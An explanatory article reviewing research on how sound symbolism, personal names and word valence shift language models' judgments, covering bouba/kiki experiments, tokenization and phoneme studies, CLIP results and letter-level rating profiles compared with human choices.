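# How the sound, name and emotional colour of words affect language models' judgments

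## Human associations and how a language model makes a judgment

Language models are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. People now use them to make judgments as well as to write. For example, models grade essays, rank job applicants, pick product names and estimate how risky a chemical is. Some of these judgments change when only a name changes. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes experiments in which language models graded identical texts under different filenames. A text tended to score slightly higher when its filename pointed to a human author than when it pointed to an AI author, and it often scored lowest when the filename was uninformative. These consistent differences were small, and the filename frequently had a larger effect that depended on the context.

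The filename here is a cue, a feature of the thing being judged that gives little or no evidence about the question asked. A bias is a systematic shift in a judgment that a cue causes. A bias may or may not be an error, and it is often hard to tell which. People show many such biases, and language models learn from what people write, so models very likely pick up at least some of them.

### Sounds, names and feelings

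Sound symbolism is the tendency to link speech sounds with qualities such as size, shape or pleasantness. It appears to some extent in real words. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) note that many English words for brittle things and breaking begin with "cr", such as "crunch" and "crackle". The best-known demonstration uses invented words, and most people match "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one.

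The share of people who do this is less certain than popular accounts suggest. The famous figure is 95% of English-speaking adults, but according to *Forms, Mechanisms, and Roles of Iconicity in Spoken Language*, a review of the field, it was published without supporting data. Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) tested 917 speakers of 25 languages in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*. Each person heard a recording of one word, chose a shape, and then did the same for the other word. The team counted only people who made both expected matches, and estimated their share at 72%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 82%. Guessing would produce 25% if the two choices were independent; the team used 50% as a stricter baseline. The raw figures ranged from 36% for Romanian to 100% for Swedish, but these extremes are uncertain because they come from only 33 and 21 participants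 respectively. An earlier pooled analysis of 13 experiments found that 89% of responses were in line with the effect. Experimental design may explain part of the gap, since presenting all the words and shapes at once seems to inflate the result.

Spelling could also play a part, because the letters in "bouba" look rounder than those in "kiki". Speakers of languages that use the Roman alphabet showed the effect somewhat more often than other speakers (75% against 63%), but 63% is well above chance, and Ćwiek and colleagues found no reliable sign that the words' appearance in other scripts explained the result. The link may not require language. Loconsole and Regolin (2026), in *Matching sounds to shapes*, found it in domestic chicks one and three days after hatching, although *Hearing shapes* notes that similar attempts with chimpanzees and gorillas failed. A model that learns only from text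 has no such instinct, so if it links "kiki" with spikiness, it learned the link from writing.

Personal names work differently because their associations are social, though these may not be accurate for any given individual. A first name can suggest sex and age. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names from the 2020 US census, each with at least a 60/40 split between the sexes. They could also sort names by how common they were among babies born in 1960 or in 2020. A surname can suggest class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) draws on records of more than four million residents of Santiago, Chile, in which high-status surnames form their own cluster and are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. Names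 can also suggest ethnicity. In a 2004 field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that the number of callbacks employers gave fictitious résumés differed substantially depending on the race suggested by the applicant's name.

The last group of associations concerns valence, which is how good or bad a word or thing feels. People who use the affect heuristic judge how risky or useful something is from that feeling, so the things they judge riskier tend to be the ones they judge less useful. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* summarises early surveys in which people rated motorcycles and nuclear power as very risky and of very little benefit, and antibiotics and vaccinations the other way round. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in domains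 from gene technology to carbon capture. The pattern is odd if the questions are taken literally, because a technology's danger and its usefulness are different facts about it, and society has little reason to keep a dangerous technology that is also useless.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated with 1,552 people the classic experiment on how judgments of risk and benefit affect each other. Participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about only one of those two qualities, and rated both again. Passages that stressed high risk, for example, lowered the judged benefit without mentioning it. Contrary to one of the four predictions, telling people that a technology had low benefit did not change how risky they judged it. Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither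 their experiment nor the original shows that feeling connects the two ratings, since people could be making a less emotional inference. This caution matters even more for language models, whose risk and benefit ratings could move in opposite directions without anyone having shown that the models feel anything.

Processing fluency, or how easily a person can read or pronounce something, can also affect how they judge it. Some experiments have found that people rate substances with hard-to-pronounce names as riskier.

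### From a prompt to a rating

Before a language model processes a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. A common first name may be a single token, while an invented word usually breaks into several. The model uses the sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

Developers first train the model on ordinary text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This procedure favours any regularity that helps prediction, whether a fact about chemistry or a habit of association. If the grandmothers in the training text are called Dorothy more often than Madison, learning this improves the model's predictions. Human associations may have a similar origin. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large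 Language Models* (2026) describes the view that people's automatic associations reflect statistical regularities in their surroundings. It cites studies in which models of word use, trained on ordinary text, showed associations resembling those psychologists find in people.

Next-word training produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant. According to Blumer and colleagues, post-training usually relies on human ratings, examples written by experts, ratings by other models, and automatic checks of things like computer code and proofs. It could plausibly strengthen or weaken an association. Raters may reward answers that share their tastes, and developers may train a model to decline to guess at someone's background.

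When a user asks a trained model to score an applicant from 1 to 10, the model predicts the score as it predicts any other text. It assigns probabilities to "6", "7" and so on, and the software picks one. Many current models write out some reasoning first, then use that reasoning as part of the text from which they predict the score. The applicant's name is in the same sequence of tokens as the qualifications, and nothing marks it as irrelevant unless the model has learned in training to discount it, so a name can in principle change any answer.

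Researchers often prefer a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options, because small leanings show up more clearly. But a model may favour one option regardless of the word, or favour whichever option is listed first. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) reports examples of both in models that process speech. MiniCPM-o-4.5 called "bouba" rounded in 90% of trials, but also called "kiki" rounded in 84%. Qwen3-Omni leaned heavily towards "rounded" when the prompt listed that option first. To guard against such artefacts, Blumer and colleagues present every pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, which makes 20,000 comparisons per model for 200 pairs of names.

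### What it can mean to absorb a bias

Someone who says that a model "absorbs" a human bias could be making any of four claims:

1. The model can report the human association when asked.
2. The model holds the association internally, whether or not anyone asks about it.
3. The association changes the model's judgments on unrelated questions.
4. The change makes those judgments worse.

Evidence for one item on this list is not evidence for the next, and a lot of confusion about biased models comes from treating it as if it were.

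It is easy to test which associations a model can report. *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) used 4,420 minimal pairs of invented words that differ in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated every word on nine scales, including size, brightness and pleasantness, and the ratings showed a distinct profile for every letter of the alphabet. This is solid evidence that the models produce such associations on request. Results with the famous words "bouba" and "kiki" are doubtful evidence even of this, because the models may be repeating the many descriptions of that experiment in their training text. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (Loakman, Li and Lin, 2024) therefore added less familiar pairs such as "Kitaki" and "Gugagu".

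To find out what a model holds, researchers have to avoid asking it outright. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, feed a model the phrase "These words are associated:", followed by the word under test and "and". They then read off how strongly the model predicts each word on a fixed list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and rescale the predictions so that the probabilities over the list sum to one. The valence of a word *t* is then

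valence(*t*) = mean of *p*(*a*, *t*) over the pleasant words *a* − mean of *p*(*b*, *t*) over the unpleasant words *b*

where *p*(*a*, *t*) is the rescaled probability that *a* follows *t*. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with human pleasantness ratings.

Probabilities of this kind are still outputs. Other researchers study the model's internal activity by training a simple classifier to recover a property from it, such as the sex a name suggests. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against reading too much into a classifier's success. Models encode properties of language that their task does not require, and a classifier's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. The better test is to remove or alter the information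 and see whether the output changes as predicted.

The most direct evidence on the gap between holding an association and acting on it comes from Abdullah X, who tested eight models with Chilean surnames. One test forced each model to spread 100 percentage points over levels of university prestige and types of secondary school, given only a surname. Seven of the eight assigned clearly more points to high-status education for elite surnames than for common ones. A second version allowed the models to reply that a surname was not enough information, and four did so every time. Two of those four, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.7 Max, had shown gaps of 41 and 37 points in the forced version. A model's refusal to state an association is therefore poor evidence that it has none.

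Abdullah X then had the models score 192 synthetic profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the surname on each profile. The surnames had little effect on the scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest association gap, at 62 points, but scored elite and common surnames within about a hundredth of a point of each other, so the gap was not evidence of discrimination in these tasks. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a nominally detectable advantage for elite names. That advantage was 0.15 points, and the model had one of the weakest associations. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the profiles laid out all the relevant evidence clearly. Surnames might matter more when the evidence is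 less clear or complete.

Hodel and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier one, although it seems at first to be the opposite. Their association scores agreed well with Mistral-7B-Instruct's own ratings of how pleasant 399 words are, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When a model rates a word's pleasantness, it reports the association itself, so the correlation doesn't show whether a word's unpleasantness would also lower the model's estimate of, say, a product's safety.

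We can say that a shift makes a judgment worse only if we have a standard for a better one, and many questions have no such standard. For this reason, Blumer and colleagues use "bias" in the statistical sense and state that they do not mean to imply errors of reasoning. For example, parents who ask a model to choose between two baby names are not asking about a fact. A model that picked the softer-sounding name nine times out of ten would have a strong bias but would have made no mistake. Someone might still object if a great many parents were getting the same nudge, but the objection would be about influence and sameness, not accuracy.

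In the surname experiment, a fixed rule gives each profile a correct score. Llama 4 Maverick missed that score by 58 points on average, so removing its 0.15-point surname effect would have left almost all of the error in place. A bias can also reduce error. Suppose an applicant deserves 70, and a model gives 60 without a name and 63 with an elite surname. The surname makes the score more accurate, but it also puts this applicant ahead of an equally good one with a common surname. Whether a name is relevant also depends on the question. A first name that was popular in 1960 is fair evidence of its bearer's age, and a model that raises its age estimate because of the name is using what it has learned. If the same name lowers the model's estimate of how well the person can program, there needs to be evidence that the name is informative about programming ability.

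## How a model can know what a word sounds like

A text model is trained without audio, and its input is a series of numbers that stand for tokens rather than letters. Yet current models write rhyming verse and rate some invented words as spikier than others. To use sound for this, a model would have to link a token to its spelling, the spelling to a pronunciation, and the pronunciation to a quality such as spikiness. It could also skip the pronunciation and link letters directly with meanings.

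### What the training text offers

English spelling is irregular, but it still shows a lot about how words sound. Words that end in "-ation", for example, nearly always rhyme. A model can learn some of the irregular cases from poems and song lyrics, because learning that "night" rhymes with "kite" helps it predict how a couplet ends. Dictionaries and language courses print pronunciations next to spellings, and people who misspell a word often write it as it sounds.

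A model can also learn links between form and meaning from a language's vocabulary. *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) cites a survey that found strong associations between particular speech sounds and meanings in vocabularies from two-thirds of the world's languages. In Siwu, a language of Ghana, "pimbilii" means a small belly and "pumbuluu" a fat one. From enough such pairs, a model could learn that "i" goes with small things and "u" with large ones without learning anything about how the two vowels sound.

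Finally, a model may repeat what people have written about sound symbolism itself. This explanation is more plausible for some models than for others. Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched about two billion image captions of the kind used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and found only 12 that contained both "kiki" and "bouba". When they prompted Stable Diffusion for pictures of "the kiki-bouba effect", the results had no coherent relation to it. The psychology articles and encyclopedias used to train a chatbot contain much more on the subject.

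Loakman and colleagues found some evidence that chatbots can draw on such written accounts. They showed GPT-4, Gemini Pro and LLaVA pictures of tiny and huge objects and asked which of two names, such as "Zil" or "Zal", suited each one. The models agreed with human raters substantially more often when the prompt explained that the sound of a word can suggest size. GPT-4 agreed with people at least 90% of the time on some pairs. The same kind of hint helped less with names for spiky and rounded objects, where agreement was usually no better than chance. Loakman and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned the link between sound and size but, without the hint, focused on other features of the pictures. The hint might equally have prompted the models to apply a textbook rule.

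### How tokens hide letters

Suppose "night" is token 4,318 and "kite" is token 9,027. These numbers don't show that the words share a "t" or that they rhyme. The model converts each number into an embedding, a long list of values that training adjusts, and any information about spelling has to enter those values indirectly.

Itzhak and Levy (2021) showed in *Models In a Spelling Bee* that the embeddings of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, held enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabularies correctly. Developers can also give a model the letters directly. The method in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) averages each token's usual embedding with a second one computed from the token's first 16 bytes, which in English are its first 16 letters.

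In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) measured how much tokenization interferes with a model's knowledge of how words sound. They collected 200 pairs of words that rhyme but differ in their last three letters, and 200 pairs that do not rhyme. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using a model's internal activity. With models of seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the classifier was right about 80% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 50% when given random numbers instead.

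Liao and Shi next put slashes between the letters, turning "boy" into "b/o/y", so that the model had to process each letter separately. The best accuracy rose for all six models they compared, from 66% to 79% for GPT-2 and from 81% to 85% for Llama 3. A model with 300 million parameters that reads text byte by byte reached 80%, matching ordinary models more than 20 times its size. So tokenization does obscure sound, although large models partly make up for it. However, the test does not fully separate sound from spelling, because a classifier could use shared letters, such as the "i" and "t" in "night" and "kite".

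Liao and Shi also found that models represented a word's sounds less well when token boundaries cut across its syllables. When they trained models further on text with phonetic transcriptions added, the models improved on three sound-related tasks and lost only about 1% on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Written pronunciation guides can therefore teach a text model about sound, though this result does not show how much models learn from the guides in ordinary training text.

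Invented words may be easier for a model to spell than common ones, because they usually break into shorter tokens, and the slash experiment suggests that shorter tokens make letters easier to use.

### Speech sounds inside a text model

In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) looked for phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language, inside Llama 3.2 1B, a small text model. They trained a classifier to list a word's phonemes from its embedding alone. It was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% with random embeddings.

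They then tested whether the model uses this information. The classifier gives each phoneme a direction in the space of embeddings, so they could replace one vowel with another by changing a word's embedding *E* as follows:

new *E* = *E* + *c*(*μ* − *ξ*)

Here *ξ* is the direction for the word's own vowel, *μ* is the direction for a different vowel, and *c* sets the strength of the change. The researchers asked the model for rhymes with "leet" and pushed the word's embedding towards the vowel in "let". As *c* increased, the model's suggestions tended to switch to words with the new vowel. This result is much stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy.

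McLaughlin and colleagues also traced the information to one attention head, a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. They ran the model on two prompts, each with a different word to rhyme, and swapped the activity of one component at a time between the runs. On a scale where 1 means a swap fully changes the preferred rhyme, this head scored 0.48 and the next highest component 0.19. The head raised the probability of an Arabic token for "sh" when the word was "plush", and of a Hindi token pronounced "een" when the word was "clean". These scripts share no letters with English, so the head seems to handle something more abstract than English spelling, although the model could have learned the correspondences from transliterated names.

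The 96% figure is harder to interpret. Letters predict most of the phonemes in an English word, so a classifier that had recovered only the spelling would also do well, and the main analysis includes no comparison that would rule this out. Unlike rhyming, judging how spiky an invented word seems is not a task about sound, so a model could have good information about pronunciation and use it to write verse but not to judge shapes.

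### The same words in letters, phonetic symbols and speech

Some newer models accept audio as well as text, which lets researchers present the same word in different forms. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for this purpose called LEX-ICON. It contains 8,052 mimetic words from English, French, Japanese and Korean, and 2,930 invented two-syllable words. Mimetic words imitate or evoke what they describe, as "boom" and "whizz" do in English. The models chose between the two ends of up to 25 scales, such as sharp to round and fast to slow. They received each word in ordinary spelling, in the International Phonetic Alphabet (which gives each speech sound its own symbol), or as synthetic speech.

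To get the expected answers for real words, Jeong and colleagues had four language models label each word from its dictionary definition, and kept a label only when all four agreed. For invented words, they used published human ratings of groups of speech sounds. They averaged the ratings for the four sounds in each word and discarded words whose average was close to neutral on a scale.

The sharp/round scale is the closest to bouba and kiki. This table shows the percentage of expected answers on it:

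| Model | Real words: spelling | Real words: phonetic alphabet | Real words: speech | Invented words: spelling | Invented words: phonetic alphabet | Invented words: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 77 | 63 | 80 | 56 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77 | 63 | 70 | 54 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 75 | 59 | 71 | 77 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 73 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 57 |

The real words are a weak test of whether a model knows what a word sounds like. A model that recognises "whizz" can answer from its meaning, and since "sharp" was the expected answer for about 70% of these words, a model that favoured it would also score well. The invented words are a better test, with the two answers almost equally common. All four models did best on them when given phonetic symbols, and three did worst when given speech.

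Sharp/round is also one of the scales on which the models score higher. Jeong and colleagues report a score that weights both answers equally, so random guessing gets about 0.50. Averaged over the four models and the 19 scales used for invented words, the score is about 0.52 for spelling, 0.55 for phonetic symbols and 0.52 for speech. Speech did help on a few scales. On masculine/feminine, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 83% of the time from speech, against 69% from spelling. But on dangerous/safe, it gave the expected answer only 19% of the time from speech, about what it would have got by calling every word safe.

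People did not do much better on this test. Ten graduate students listened to a sample of the real and invented words, and their average score on sharp/round was 0.58. The labels for invented words come from a formula based on averaged ratings, so a model can outscore individual listeners by matching the formula. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model judges the sound of words as a person does.

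Jeong and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which is how strongly the model connects one part of its input with another. For each speech sound, they compared its connection to the expected answer with its connection to the other answer, scaling the two to add up to 1, so 0.5 would mean no preference. For invented words, the average for the expected answer was 0.523 with phonetic symbols and 0.506 with speech, and it rose towards the later layers. Some individual patterns match human associations, with "p" and "k" connected more strongly to "sharp" and "m" and "n" to "round". But the averages are only slightly above 0.5, and they may be inflated because they include only trials that the model answered as expected. They also don't show that the connections caused the answers.

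### Models that listen to people

Synthetic speech might lack something that listeners rely on. *Hearing Like Humans?* describes tests of eight speech models on human recordings, which its researchers compared with ratings from people. In the largest test, each model heard 536 invented words spoken by one American woman and rated each on two seven-point scales, one for how rounded it sounded and one for how pointed. The researchers combined the two into a single score:

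score = (rounded + (8 − pointed)) / 2

They then correlated each model's scores with the average human scores. Human ratings are noisy, so the team estimated the highest correlation a model could reach by checking how well one half of the human ratings predicted the other. This ceiling was 0.843. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached 0.470, and three of the eight models showed no reliable correlation.

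The models' ratings also failed to reflect spectral tilt, the acoustic cue that best predicts human ratings. Spectral tilt describes how a sound's energy is spread between low and high frequencies. The researchers tested whether words with similar spectral tilt received similar ratings. The correlation was 0.431 for people and at most 0.058 for any model. Across ten acoustic cues, the highest correlation for any model was 0.104.

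A model might do badly because it has no clear notion of "rounded" or "pointed". To test this, the researchers asked the four models that accept images to rate 90 abstract shapes, without sound, on the same scales. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.94 to 0.97, against a ceiling of 0.99. The models could apply the scales to shapes, so the weakness must lie in how they handle speech.

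One result seems to contradict this. When the models had to match a recording of "bouba" or "kiki" to one of two shapes, Gemini 3.5 Flash made the expected match every time, while people did so 81% of the time for "bouba" and 62% for "kiki". The researchers suggest that the model may simply have recognised two famous words. They also asked, without showing any shapes, whether the recording sounded rounded or pointed. Gemini 3.5 Flash called "kiki" rounded every time when asked in English and pointed every time when asked in Japanese. The recording was identical, so the difference cannot have come from the sound, which counts against hearing as the explanation for the matches.

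### Conflicting results from image-and-text models

Researchers disagree most sharply about the bouba/kiki effect in models that combine images and text. Much of the disagreement concerns CLIP, which encodes pictures and text as points in a shared space. Its developers trained it to place a picture close to its own caption and far from other captions.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor reported strong evidence for the effect in 2023. They built 648 invented words, half from letters with sharp associations, such as "kitaki", and half from letters with round ones, such as "bodubo". They then chose ten adjectives like "spiky" and ten like "chubby", and used their positions in CLIP's space to define a direction from round to sharp. The score of an invented word *w* was

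score(*w*) = *v* · *a*

where *v* is the word's position and *a* is the round-to-sharp direction, both scaled to length 1. If someone picked a sharp-lettered and a round-lettered word at random, the sharp-lettered one would have the higher score 77% of the time. For Stable Diffusion they scored the pictures that it generated from each word, and the figure was 74%.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues re-tested CLIP in 2025 with methods closer to the human experiments, and found little or no effect. They tested two versions of CLIP on pairs of abstract shapes that differed only in whether their lines were curved or straight. They took CLIP's most probable label for each shape, and counted a success only if both shapes in a pair received suitable labels. CLIP succeeded about 80% of the time with ordinary adjectives, but was mostly at chance with invented words. In a second test, they put both shapes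 in one image and measured which side contributed more to CLIP's match with a word. CLIP did not reliably beat chance there either with the classic pairs, "bouba" and "kiki" and "maluma" and "takete".

These results can both be right, because the two teams measured different things. The 2023 score for CLIP compares text with text, and shows that "kitaki" lies nearer to "spiky" than "bodubo" does. The re-test required CLIP to connect an invented word with an unfamiliar drawing, which is closer to what people do in the original experiment.

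The studies also scored the models differently. Alper and Averbuch-Elor ranked 648 words, which can reveal a slight but consistent preference. Kouwenhoven and colleagues kept only the top label, which can miss such a preference, especially since CLIP tended to choose the same few labels whatever the image. However, they chose this method because an earlier study had found a small effect with it and none when using all the probabilities, which weakens the scoring explanation. The models differed as well, since Alper and Averbuch-Elor used a large open version of CLIP, and the re-test included an older and smaller design.

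The choice of adjectives may also have contributed to this result. Nine of the ten round adjectives contain an "o" or a "u", compared with four of the ten sharp ones. Seven of the sharp adjectives contain an "e" or an "i", compared with two of the round ones. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used the same vowels to separate their round and sharp invented words. If CLIP places words with similar spellings close together, part of the 77% could reflect shared letters.

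This cannot be the whole explanation for Stable Diffusion, because Alper and Averbuch-Elor also counted corners in its pictures with a standard image-processing program. Pictures for the sharp-lettered words had 12.75 corners on average, and those for the round-lettered words had 11.47. The difference is small, but chance could not plausibly produce it across 32,400 pictures. People who tried to match such pictures to the invented words behind them were right only 55% of the time, although they reached 73% for "kiki" and "bouba".

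Evidence from Japanese suggests that models learn sound associations from vocabulary. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe a study that applied the 2023 method to Japanese image-and-text models and did not find the expected effect, although Japanese speakers show it strongly. Japanese has many mimetic words in which "p", usually a sharp sound in these experiments, goes with roundness, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby) and "puku-puku" (puffing up). A model that had learned its associations from Japanese vocabulary would therefore not show the usual pattern. However, Alper and Averbuch-Elor found a weak to moderate effect in a multilingual image generator with prompts in Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian. That model may have carried over associations from English.

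### Sound or spelling

Patterns in vocabulary are the best explanation so far for how models judge unfamiliar invented words. Alper and Averbuch-Elor found that two of four encoders trained only on text separated sharp-lettered from round-lettered words about as well as CLIP, at 76% and 74%, while the two smallest did little or no better than chance. So a model can learn the association without pictures or speech. Access to real speech has helped models surprisingly little. Captions about the bouba/kiki effect are too rare to explain Stable Diffusion's results, though written discussion of the effect remains a good explanation for success with "bouba" and "kiki" themselves.

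The work on rhyme shows that text models learn about pronunciation, so their judgments could be biased by sound itself. To show that they are, an experiment would have to hold sound constant and vary spelling. "Catherine" and "Katherine" sound the same, so a bias based on sound would treat them alike, while a bias based on spelling could favour either. Most experiments, including the one that changed single letters in invented words, cannot separate the two biases because changing a letter usually changes the sound too.

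Jeong and colleagues come closest to separating sound from spelling, since they wrote the same invented words in both ordinary spelling and phonetic symbols. On sharp/round, the four models scored 6 to 19 percentage points lower with ordinary spelling. A model that worked out the pronunciation before judging should have scored nearly as well with ordinary spelling. For text models, "phonetic bias" is therefore better called spelling bias until someone shows that it follows sound when sound and spelling disagree. The two usually agree in English, because letters such as "p" and "m" nearly always stand for the same sounds, so a spelling bias will often look like a sound bias. Words with silent letters or alternative spellings would distinguish the two biases.

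## What models read into invented words

Many of these experiments use invented words because a model can judge a real word by its meaning. Whatever a model reads into an invented word such as "brov" must come from the word's form or from real words it resembles.

A single rating of "brov" would be hard to interpret. If a model gives it 60 out of 100 for heaviness, the reason could be the "o", the "br", the length of the word or a habit of answering 60. Researchers can control for most of these by also asking about "brev", which forms a minimal pair with "brov" because only one letter differs. Anything else that affects the ratings should affect both words about equally, so subtracting one rating from the other largely removes it.

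### From two ratings to an effect size

In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, Gexin Zhao applied this method to the whole alphabet in four steps:

1. Zhao had Claude Opus 4.6 write minimal pairs with words of four to six letters, then screened out real words and unusual consonant clusters. The remaining 4,420 pairs covered all 220 possible contrasts between two vowels or two consonants, with about 20 pairs for each.
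2. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated every word five times on nine scales from 0 to 100. The scales were size, shape (round to spiky), brightness, texture, speed, temperature, pleasantness, weight and elevation.
3. Zhao averaged each model's five ratings of a word, then subtracted the average for one word in a pair from the average for the other.
4. For each contrast and scale, Zhao turned the differences into a single number called Cohen's *d*.

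The formula for *d* is

*d* = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences

Here is an example for the contrast between "e" and "o". These weight ratings are made up:

| Pair | Rating with "e" | Rating with "o" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| brev / brov | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| egme / ogmo | 45 | 53 | 8 |
| preft / proft | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| nesk / nosk | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| flemp / flomp | 47 | 53 | 6 |

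The mean difference is 30/5 = 6 points. The differences lie 14, 2, −2, −14 and 0 points from that mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 400. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of pairs, gives a variance of 100, so the standard deviation is 10 and *d* = 6/10 = 0.6.

*d* measures how consistent a shift is as well as how big it is, because the formula divides by the spread. A shift of one point would have a very large *d* if it hardly varied from pair to pair. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.6 means the "o" word gets the higher weight rating in about 73% of pairs. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

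### A profile for every letter

The average absolute value of *d* across all contrasts, scales and models was 0.59. Random variation alone would also give an average above zero, because absolute values can't cancel out, but with 20 pairs per contrast it would be only about 0.2. Of the 220 contrasts, 218 made a statistically significant difference on at least one scale, and 192 on three or more. The effect was also 1.2 to 1.5 times as large when the letter appeared twice in a word, as expected if the letter itself causes the effect.

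Each letter had its own pattern of ratings. The models rated words with "i" as smaller, brighter, faster and lighter, and words with "o" as larger, darker and heavier. But the nine scales overlap heavily. Across the 26 letters, the correlation was 0.95 between size and weight and −0.95 between pleasantness and roughness, so letters that made words seem rougher nearly always made them seem less pleasant too. The shape scale may also force a choice between rounded and pointed that people would not make, since *Hearing Like Humans?* notes that listeners can find an invented word somewhat of both.

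Not every model produces such profiles. Zhao ran the same procedure on two models with downloadable weights and compared all the ratings with the choices people made on 440 pairs. The three commercial models together matched the human choice on 80.8% of the pairs. Llama 3.3 70B matched it on 65.8%, and OLMo 2 13B on 56.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. OLMo 2 also gave inconsistent ratings when it rated the same words again.

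### Whether people agree

Zhao preregistered four experiments with human participants. Participants read or heard two invented words and chose one in answer to a question such as "Which feels heavier?", so guessing would score 50%.

| Experiment | Participants | Word pairs | Choices that matched the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, selected pairs | 93 | 54 | 85.3% |
| Reading, all 220 contrasts | 688 | 440 | 65.7% |
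| Listening, selected pairs | 155 | 30 | 76.7% |
| Listening, 40 contrasts drawn at random | 452 | 40 | 68.4% |

For the first experiment, Zhao chose pairs on which the models showed large and consistent effects. Almost 99% of participants, for example, found "laxbix" spikier than "lambim", and 92.5% found "brob" bigger than "brib". The second experiment used two randomly drawn pairs for every contrast, and agreement fell to 65.7%.

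This drop cuts the models' advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, from 35 points to 16. Selection inflates the higher figure because it favours both the contrasts with the strongest real effects and the pairs whose ratings happened to be extreme. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary surnames and chemical names, since nobody chose their letters for their effect on a spikiness scale. Even that figure is somewhat inflated, because Zhao tested each contrast only on the scale where the models had shown the largest effect. A random contrast on a random scale would probably give a lower one.

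Agreement also varied by scale. It was 76.4% for shape and 71.5% for pleasantness, but only 57.8% for size and 57.5% for elevation. For temperature it was 53.7%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, though only two contrasts tested it.

The models were still good at predicting what most people would choose. The majority agreed with them on 191 of the 220 contrasts, even though about a third of individual choices differed from the models'. The letter also mattered much more than the rest of the word. Zhao compared the share of people who chose the word with a given letter across the two pairs for each contrast, and found a correlation of 0.83.

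In the listening experiments, native speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic heard synthetic speech without seeing the spelling. On the 40 randomly drawn contrasts, agreement ranged from 64.4% for Arabic speakers to 70.7% for Japanese speakers. Among non-native English speakers, agreement did not depend on how well they said they understood English.

The 68.4% average mainly shows that listeners share associations with readers and with Zhao; it does not measure agreement with the models. The 40 contrasts were random, but for 20 of them Zhao reused a word pair from the reading experiments on which at least 75% of readers had agreed, and took the readers' choice as the prediction. For the other 20, Zhao wrote a new question, such as "Which feels more rolling and continuous?", and predicted the answer without consulting the models. One prediction clearly failed, as only 35.8%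 of listeners chose the expected word for the contrast between "c" and "j".

Zhao compared the models' choices with the listeners' across all 70 spoken contrasts and found a strong correlation of 0.885. However, 30 of those contrasts came from the set that Zhao had selected because the models agreed on them.

### Predicting a letter from its pronunciation

To test whether a letter's pronunciation explains its profile, Zhao also assigned each letter a typical speech sound, described by features such as whether the vocal cords vibrate and where the tongue goes. Zhao then fitted a regression to predict *d* for a pair of consonants from the differences between their features.

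To test such a regression fairly, a researcher has to hold back some of the data. When Zhao held back one pair at a time, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the true values. When Zhao held back every pair that contained a particular letter, the correlation fell to 0.49. A second measure, *R*², fell from 0.75 to −0.16. Its formula is

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

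A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0. A negative score means the predictions were worse than always predicting the mean. They still got the direction of the effect right for most letters but were badly wrong about its size, especially for "h", "r" and "l", which have no close relatives among the other consonants.

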